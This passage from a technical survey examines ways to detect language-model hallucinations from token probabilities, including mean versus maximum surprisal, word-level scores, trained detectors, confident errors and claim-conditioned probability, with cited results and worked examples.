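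The question-answering results have a different problem. The length bias in their labels favours scores that rise with length, as these do. Among correct answers, the rank correlation between risk and word count was 0.43 for the worst word, 0.28 for the word pair and 0.22 for the minimum token probability. At a threshold that caught 80% of the wrong answers, the worst-word score flagged 25% of the shortest quarter of correct answers and 77% of the longest quarter. The word-pair score flagged 30% and 71%.

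The word pair beat the minimum token probability by about 8 points on CoQA and 7 on SQuAD, where the label problem seems worst, but by only 2 on Natural Questions and 1 on TriviaQA. On SimpleQA, where a model judge labeled the answers, the pair had an AUROC of 51.8% and the minimum had 61.5%. That result comes from one model, but it is a reason to doubt that averaging over pairs improves detection of wrong short answers.

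The gain also depends on the model. When three models answered TriviaQA questions with random sampling instead of greedy decoding, the pair scored about 10 points higher than the minimum for Gemma 2, less than half a point higher for Llama 2, and slightly lower for Qwen2.5.

Splitting text into words at spaces also causes problems in languages written without spaces. In a set of 443 Japanese responses, 229 contained no spaces, so the whole response counted as one word and its score was the average token probability. A Japanese word splitter raised AUROC by 3 to 4 points. A Thai word splitter lowered it by more than 12 points on translations, where mean surprisal was already the best score.

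### Using one threshold on different data

A detector needs a threshold, and a user rarely has labeled answers for every new kind of question. Qiao and colleagues therefore chose a threshold on one question-answering collection and applied it unchanged to the other three. The chosen threshold maximized the share of wrong answers flagged minus the share of right answers flagged. Repeating this from each of the four collections, with four models and two kinds of label, gave 96 transfers.

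They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of wrong answers flagged and the share of right answers passed.

| Score | Average balanced accuracy after transfer |
|---|---|
| Worst word | 69.6% |
| Worst two neighbouring words | 69.3% |
| Worst two neighbouring tokens | 65.7% |
| Semantic entropy, which needs several responses | 64.5% |
| Minimum token probability | 64.3% |

Scoring an answer by its worst pair of neighbouring words is 5 points better than using the minimum token probability, but scoring it by its single worst word is just as good. The improvement therefore comes from grouping tokens into words, not from averaging neighbouring words. This may be because grouping discards white space. About half of the answers contain a line break, and a line break at the start or end of an answer can be its least likely token even though it isn't part of any word.

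Even the best scores transferred unevenly. For the word pair, the average ranged from 62.4% to 75.1% depending on the source and target collections. The same reference-based labels were used to choose and test the thresholds, so part of the stability may come from a length bias that the four collections share.

### Long reasoning traces

Some models write thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer, which makes dilution much worse. Suppose a trace of 20,000 tokens contains a confused passage of 200 tokens, each with 0.5 more surprisal than usual. The mean over the whole trace rises by 0.005, while the mean over a 2,000-token window containing the passage rises by 0.05. A window that wide still averages out isolated high-surprisal tokens.

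*Deep Think with Confidence* (2025) compares the average confidence of a whole trace with the confidence of its least confident stretches. To score those stretches, it slides a window along the trace and averages over the lowest tenth of the windows. This score separated correct traces from incorrect ones better than the overall average did. The method uses these scores to choose among many traces for the same problem, though each score requires only one trace.

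Averages of a model's internal states have the same problem. In *Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained small classifiers to spot the reasoning steps that introduce an error. If the input is an average of the states of all tokens so far, each new step changes it less, so late steps become hard to tell apart. They averaged only within the current step and gave later tokens more weight, with the last token getting $e$ (about 2.7) times the weight of the first. This raised AUROC from 82.3% to 87.8% on Llama 3.1 8B, from 81.0% to 86.7% on Qwen2.5 7B and from 90.4% to 93.3% on a DeepSeek model. Another language model, Claude 4.5, produced the labels, and humans checked a sample.

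This weighting is consistent with Orgad and colleagues' finding that internal states are more informative at the end of an answer than at its start.

### Combining the mean and the maximum

A score can also combine the extreme and the mean. Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*, first tested whether token entropies carry information beyond their mean. For ten models and eight question-answering datasets, they compared the entropies of all tokens in hallucinated responses with those in correct ones. The two distributions differed significantly in 72 of the 80 settings. After they subtracted each group's mean, the distributions differed in all 80, so they differ in shape as well as in mean.

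The differences are small, however. The median distance between the two cumulative distributions was 0.10, so for most entropy values, the share of tokens below that value differed between the two groups by less than ten percentage points. With thousands of tokens per group, even a small difference is statistically significant.

Their score first builds a reference from the token entropies of other responses. Let $\hat F(h)$ be the share of reference tokens with an entropy of at most $h$. The score is then

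$$\sqrt{\hat F(\bar h)\,\hat F(h_{\max})},$$

where $\bar h$ is the mean entropy of the new response and $h_{\max}$ its maximum. If the mean is higher than 60% of the reference tokens and the maximum higher than 97%, the score is $\sqrt{0.60 \times 0.97} = 0.76$.

This compromise gets closer to the mean as responses get longer. If a response's tokens are independent draws from the reference distribution, $\hat F(h_{\max})$ averages $T/(T+1)$, which is 0.93 for 13 tokens and 0.995 for 200. In long responses this factor is close to 1 whether or not there is an error, so the score depends almost entirely on the mean.

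The combined score did only slightly better than perplexity. Averaged over the eight datasets, its AUROC was 66.5%, compared with 66.0% for perplexity, on Llama 3 8B, and 67.8%, compared with 67.4%, on GPT-4o mini. Villani and colleagues had also tried 44 ways of summarizing the entropies, and this formula ranked best on average. They built the reference and tested the score on the same 500 responses per setting, so even this small gain may be overstated.

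### Letting a trained detector choose

A detector with enough labeled examples can learn its own way to summarize token scores. In *HALT*, Shapiro, Taneja and Goel (2026) treat the log-probabilities of the 20 most likely tokens at each position as a time series. A small recurrent network processes the series in both directions and returns a probability that the response contains a hallucination. They trained it on about 60,000 labeled responses, using teacher forcing to compute the log-probabilities, and tested it on ten kinds of task, six of them absent from the training data.

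Shapiro and colleagues measure performance with macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for wrong and right responses. The best model given only summary statistics of each response reached 0.430, and the full network reached 0.670. A network given a single log-probability per position still reached 0.593. They conclude that reducing the sequence to a few numbers loses useful information.

The gap probably overstates the loss. Weighted random guessing scores 0.507 on this test and the summary models scored lower, which suggests that their thresholds were badly placed as well as that the signal was weak. On RAGTruth, perplexity had a macro-F1 of 26.0% against the network's 65.7%. The network's lead was much smaller in AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold: 70.7% against 63.0% for perplexity.

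The choice between extreme and mean also arises in pooling, the step where the network reduces one vector per token to a single vector for the response. Shapiro and colleagues averaged only the 15% of positions where the network responded most strongly. Averaging all positions instead lowered macro-F1 by 1.8 points, and taking the maximum lowered it by 2.4. The exact share mattered little, since any share between 5% and 50% gave results within 0.8 points of the 15% version.

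A learned summary transfers poorly between models. The score of the detector trained on Llama 3.1 8B fell from 0.670 to 0.540 when it was applied to log-probabilities from Qwen2.5 7B. The score of the detector trained on Qwen fell from 0.627 to 0.51 when applied to Llama, which is about the level of weighted guessing. Each model therefore needs its own detector, but training one takes less than half an hour on a single graphics processor.

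Niu, Haddadi and Pang (2025), in *Robust Hallucination Detection in LLMs via Adaptive Token Selection*, use the mean score of the $k$ worst tokens, but their scores come from a classifier that reads the model's internal states. For a response of $l$ tokens, $k = \lfloor l/10 \rfloor + 1$, which gives 2 for the 13-token bridge sentence and 21 for a 200-token text. The training labels mark only whether the whole response is wrong, and the classifier learns to raise the top scores in wrong responses and lower them in right ones. On average across two datasets and two models, this method beat always using the last token by 2% and the first token by 6%. Niu and colleagues didn't compare it with taking the maximum or the mean over all tokens.

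Fujikawa and Sato (2026), in *Max-pooling Network Revisited*, analyze why the mean is a poor choice for such detectors. Their network computes many features for each token and keeps the largest value of each feature, so different tokens can supply different features. Suppose only $s$ of the $T$ tokens carry evidence of an error, and the features are zero at all the others. The squared size of the training signal is then larger with the maximum than with the mean, by a factor that grows at least in proportion to $(T/s)^2$. With two informative tokens in 130, $(T/s)^2$ is 4,225. On answers that mostly averaged between 6 and 35 tokens, the detector performed about as well as a version of Niu and colleagues' method that also sampled several responses.

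A maximum ignores every token except the highest-scoring one, which is why it can work better in a trained detector than on raw probabilities. Training can teach the network to give a harmless rare surname a feature value near zero, an adjustment that surprisal lacks.

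## Confident errors and harmless surprises

A trained detector can learn which surprising tokens to ignore, but no score computed only from token probabilities can distinguish a falsehood from true statements if the model gives them the same probabilities. Villani and colleagues point out that if token entropies have the same distribution in hallucinated and correct text, no statistical test on them has any power. They give the example of a model trained on incorrect data.

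If many unreliable web pages credited the bridge to Karl Brandt in 1937 and the model learned from them, it might give "Karl", "Brandt", "19" and "37" probabilities of 0.97, 0.98, 0.98 and 0.96. The false sentence's maximum surprisal would fall from 2.53 to 0.36, now at the token "and", and its mean would be 0.08. The true viaduct sentence, with its unusual verb "conceived", has a maximum of 3.22 and a mean of 0.37. The mean, the maximum and the compromises between them, including the quantile and the worst word pair, would all rank the true sentence as riskier than the false one.

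### Hallucinations with low surprisal

Qiao and colleagues counted such misses on the RAGTruth responses, 411 of which contain a hallucination. They called a hallucinated response high-confidence if its mean surprisal was no higher than the median for correct responses from the same model. For each score, they then set a threshold that flagged 10% of the correct responses.

| Score | High-confidence hallucinations caught | Other hallucinations caught |
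|---|---|---|
| Mean surprisal | 0% | 7.7% |
| Worst word | 3.0% | 13.0% |
| Minimum token probability | 3.6% | 12.7% |
| Worst two neighbouring tokens | 5.9% | 15.0% |
| Worst two neighbouring words | 9.4% | 14.7% |

Mean surprisal catches 0% by definition, because every high-confidence hallucination lies at or below the median of the correct responses, and a threshold that flags only 10% of correct responses lies above that median. The other figures do not follow from the definition, but they are also poor. Flagging 10% of responses at random would catch about 10% of each group, so even the word pair did no better than chance on the high-confidence hallucinations. That group is probably large. Mean surprisal did no better than guessing on RAGTruth, so about half of the hallucinated responses should fall below the median of the correct ones.

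The word-pair score caught one response's false claim that France opposed Indian involvement in the Vietnam War because the words "opposed Indian" had an average probability of only about 0.003. In another response, a user had asked how to bake hard-boiled eggs. The model said to bake them at 300 °F for 15 to 20 minutes, although the passages in the prompt gave no oven instructions. The mean surprisal was only 0.15, and the word pair with the lowest average probability was the harmless "Based on", at 0.50. Both scores placed this response at the 1st percentile, among the safest.

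The Vietnam error reversed a relation between countries and produced an unlikely phrase. Baking instructions are common in recipes, and a model can write them fluently whether or not they appear in the prompt. A token's probability depends on both the prompt and what the model learned in training, so a high probability doesn't show that the source supports the text.

### How common confident errors are

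A model can also be confidently wrong about something it normally gets right. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) kept only questions that a model had answered correctly in one greedy attempt and five sampled ones. They then put each question in a different setting, such as a message from a child with a big school project, and collected the wrong answers. They tested base and instruction-tuned versions of Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, and the base version of Gemma 2 27B.

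One study measured certainty by the probability of the first answer token, by the gap between the two most probable tokens and by semantic entropy. For each measure, it used the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers still counted as certain.

In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) repeated the test with 56 prompts and found rates from 9% to 43%. For four of the models, the table shows the share of wrong answers that counted as certain.

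| Model | TriviaQA, first-token probability | Natural Questions, first-token probability | TriviaQA, semantic entropy | Natural Questions, semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 17.6% | 39.6% | 11.2% | 20.0% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 22.4% | 28.7% | 22.8% | 31.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 27.4% | 30.1% | 14.9% | 19.7% |
| Gemma 2 9B Instruct | 24.8% | 28.7% | 20.7% | 24.0% |

These are shares of the errors on questions the model can answer, not of all hallucinations. They leave out falsehoods that the model learned as facts, which it probably states with at least as much confidence. They may also overstate the problem for the minimum token probability, because an answer such as "Adam Levine" can begin with a likely token and have a less likely one in the surname.

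The same questions tend to produce confident errors under different prompts, so chance doesn't explain these errors. For Mistral 7B on Natural Questions, the confident errors from two prompts overlapped by 40.6% on average, compared with 13.6% for random samples of errors. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Delusions of Large Language Models*, also found high-confidence errors across model families and sizes. These errors were harder to correct than ordinary hallucinations, whether by fine-tuning or by asking the model to reconsider.

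Instruction tuning, the training that teaches a model to follow requests, seems to make models more confident in their errors. About 20% of the base Mistral model's errors had a first-token probability of at least 0.5. For the instruction-tuned version, about 20% had a probability of at least 0.9. That is a surprisal of 0.11 or less, as low as that of many grammatical words.

Yeom and colleagues found a similar effect in cases where a model gave the right answer substantial probability but began its answer with a wrong token. In instruction-tuned Qwen models, the average probability of that wrong token rose from 0.31 at 0.8 billion parameters to 0.57 at 72 billion. In Llama models it rose from 0.33 at 1 billion to 0.49 at 70 billion. In base models it stayed near 0.30 at every size, so size alone doesn't account for the increase.

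Newer commercial models make confident errors too. In *From Tokens to Semantics*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) tested three OpenAI models, the newest of them GPT-5.4, and the open model Llama 3.3 70B on seven datasets, usually sampling ten responses to each question. For 39% to 99% of the questions that produced hallucinations, depending on the dataset, all the responses had the same meaning, so semantic entropy was zero. Token uncertainty helped with some of these, but 21% to 56% of the hallucinated cases had lower token uncertainty than the median correct one, where an uninformative score would give 50%. The token score drew on all the sampled responses, so a score from one response may do worse.

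Training a model to admit doubt can leave detectors with the errors that are harder to catch. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B trivia questions in up to 30 paraphrases, under several instructions and decoding settings. They looked for persistent confident errors, meaning questions a model answered wrongly on every attempt without expressing doubt. These made up 36% of all errors when the instructions asked only for an answer, and seven uncertainty-based detectors missed an average of 34% of them.

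When one of the instructions allowed the model to say "I don't know", persistent confident errors fell to 4% of the total, but the detectors missed 50% of those that remained. The miss rate varied widely between detectors. Some used internal states or compared several responses, so the result applies to uncertainty signals in general, not to the mean or minimum in particular.

### Five sources of harmless surprise

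False alarms occur when a correct text contains an improbable token. Averaging dilutes this harmless surprise just as it dilutes an error, but the maximum equals that token's surprisal unless another token is more surprising.

The table shows five ways this can happen, with made-up probabilities. Each row describes a true thirteen-token sentence whose other twelve tokens each have a surprisal of 0.1.

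| Source of surprise | Example | Probability | Maximum surprisal | Mean surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare but correct name | "Vogt", the designer's actual surname | 0.03 | 3.51 | 0.36 |
| Choice between synonyms | "straddles" the valley, where "crosses" or "spans" was likelier | 0.02 | 3.91 | 0.39 |
| Opening of a sentence | "Completed in 1934, the viaduct", where "The" was likelier | 0.05 | 3.00 | 0.32 |
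| Odd token split | "Vo" and "gt" in place of the single token "Vogt" | 0.01 | 4.61 | 0.45 |
| Unlucky draw | "duly" in "the viaduct duly opened" | 0.001 | 6.91 | 0.62 |

All five true sentences have a higher maximum than the original bridge sentence's 2.53, so the maximum ranks them as riskier. Only the unlucky draw also has a higher mean than the bridge sentence's 0.48.

A correct name can be improbable because the model has seen it only a few times. A warning is still reasonable, because most names with such a low probability are wrong if the model's probabilities are reliable. But a model can also have low certainty about an answer it knows. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, many correct answers had low certainty even though the model had answered the same questions correctly every time before.

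Uncertainty about synonyms and sentence openings is harmless because the alternatives don't conflict. A sentence about the viaduct can begin with its name, its location or its date, so the model spreads probability over all three. In the egg response, the model was least confident about the opening words "Based on". Sentence openings also caused extra false alarms in ChatGPT's biographies.

Because of how the program stores text, several token sequences can spell the same word, and the model usually gives nearly all the probability to one of them. An odd split can therefore have a high surprisal even when the word is likely. If the model gives "Vogt" 0.90 as a single token and "Vo" 0.01, drawing "Vo" produces a surprisal of 4.61, although the name had a total probability of about 0.91.

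Unlucky draws come from sampling, and they depend on the temperature, a setting that makes unlikely tokens more or less likely to be drawn. At temperature $\tau$, the program draws each token $w$ with probability

$$\frac{p_t(w)^{1/\tau}}{\sum_{v \in V} p_t(v)^{1/\tau}}.$$

Suppose one token has a probability of 0.90 and a hundred others have 0.001 each. The chance of drawing one of the hundred is 10% at a temperature of 1 and 52% at 1.5, but only about 0.01% at 0.5. Greedy decoding never picks them. If the score uses the original probabilities, each of the hundred has a surprisal of 6.91 nats.

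Unlikely draws seem to matter little on short answers. When Qiao and colleagues raised the sampling temperature on TriviaQA questions from 0.2 to 1.0, the AUROC of the minimum token probability rose slightly, from 69.1% to 72.1% for Gemma 2, from 67.7% to 71.3% for Llama 2 and from 83.2% to 85.6% for Qwen2.5. An unlikely draw in a two-word answer often changes the answer itself, so it is more likely to be an error than one in a long response, which has many more places where an unlikely word is harmless.

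Some of these problems have partial remedies. Averaging token probabilities within a word reduces the effect of an unusual split into tokens, since probabilities of 0.01 and 0.99 average 0.50. Scoring only key concepts excludes many synonyms and openings, but still includes rare correct names.

### Claim-conditioned probability

*Fact-Checking the Output of Large Language Models via Token-Level Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) addresses false alarms caused by wording more directly. When a model writes about a bridge, it may be uncertain whether to mention the designer or the length, whether to write "designed" or "conceived", and whether the designer was Karl or Otto. Only the last uncertainty bears on whether the claim is true, and claim-conditioned probability is meant to measure only that one.

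At each position, the method takes the model's most probable alternatives and puts each one into the claim in place of the chosen word. A classifier trained to recognize implication and contradiction then compares the new claim with the original. Let $E_t$ contain the chosen word and the alternatives that agree with it, and let $C_t$ contain those that contradict it. The method ignores alternatives that do neither. The score for the word is

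$$\mathrm{CCP}(y_t) = \frac{\sum_{w \in E_t} p_t(w)}{\sum_{w \in E_t} p_t(w) + \sum_{w \in C_t} p_t(w)}.$$

The numerator adds up the probabilities of different wordings of the same claim, so a synonym doesn't count as doubt. The denominator leaves out neutral alternatives, so doubt about which claim to make doesn't count either. A claim's risk score is 1 minus the product of its words' scores. A word with no contradicting alternatives scores 1 and leaves the product unchanged, so adding such words to a claim doesn't raise its risk score.

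The table applies the formula to versions of the earlier examples, using ten alternatives at most.

| Word | Alternatives that agree | Alternatives that contradict | Token probability | Claim-conditioned probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "conceived" | "designed" 0.80 | none | 0.04 | 1.00 |
| "Karl", where the model could also have begun "the engineer Karl Brandt" | none | "Otto" 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.80 |
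| "Karl", one of many possible names | none | nine names at 0.08 each | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| "Karl", learned from unreliable pages | none | "Otto" 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.99 |

In the second row, "the" has a probability of 0.90 and drops out because it neither confirms nor contradicts the name. The method removes false alarms about wording but keeps the warning when the model is unsure which name is right. It can't help in the last row, where the model is confident in the wrong designer. It also still flags a rare correct name if the model gives similar probabilities to several others.

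The paper reports that the method strongly outperformed its baselines on biographies written by seven models in four languages. In a human evaluation, the method was competitive with a fact-checking tool that uses external knowledge.

Claim-conditioned probability did less well in the later test by Yeh and colleagues. On ChatGPT's biographies, it did better than plain surprisal among the phrases it rated riskiest but no better across the full ranking, possibly because many phrases have no contradicting alternative among the top ten. Those phrases all get a risk near zero, so the score can't rank them against each other. The alternatives also came from Llama 3 8B, so they reflected that model's uncertainty rather than ChatGPT's.

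The method also takes more compute than the simple scores. With ten alternatives per position, the classifier makes up to 2,000 comparisons for a 200-token response. The model still has to generate only one response.

### Using the scores

A low token probability is a reason to check the passage around it. Readers can look up an improbable name or year, and can often dismiss an improbable verb or opening word at a glance. To tell these cases apart, they need the token's position as well as its score.

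A high probability is weak evidence that a passage is true. On RAGTruth, the word-pair score flagged between 9.4% and 14.7% of the hallucinated responses, depending on their confidence, and 10% of the correct ones. Even if it had flagged 14.7% of all 411 hallucinated responses, it would have left 351 of them unflagged, along with 439 correct responses. Hallucinations would then make up 44% of the unflagged responses, barely less than their 46% share of all responses.

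Detecting confident errors takes information from outside the model. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about errors that come from wrong knowledge, which can stay confident and consistent. It calls comparison with external evidence the most direct way to detect them. A program that looks up only passages with low token probabilities will miss these errors, so claims where a mistake would do serious harm need checking whatever their token probabilities.

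Using external knowledge doesn't guarantee a correction either. In tests by Kim and colleagues, methods that used it corrected only about 20% of the persistent confident errors they flagged, while the other methods corrected almost none.
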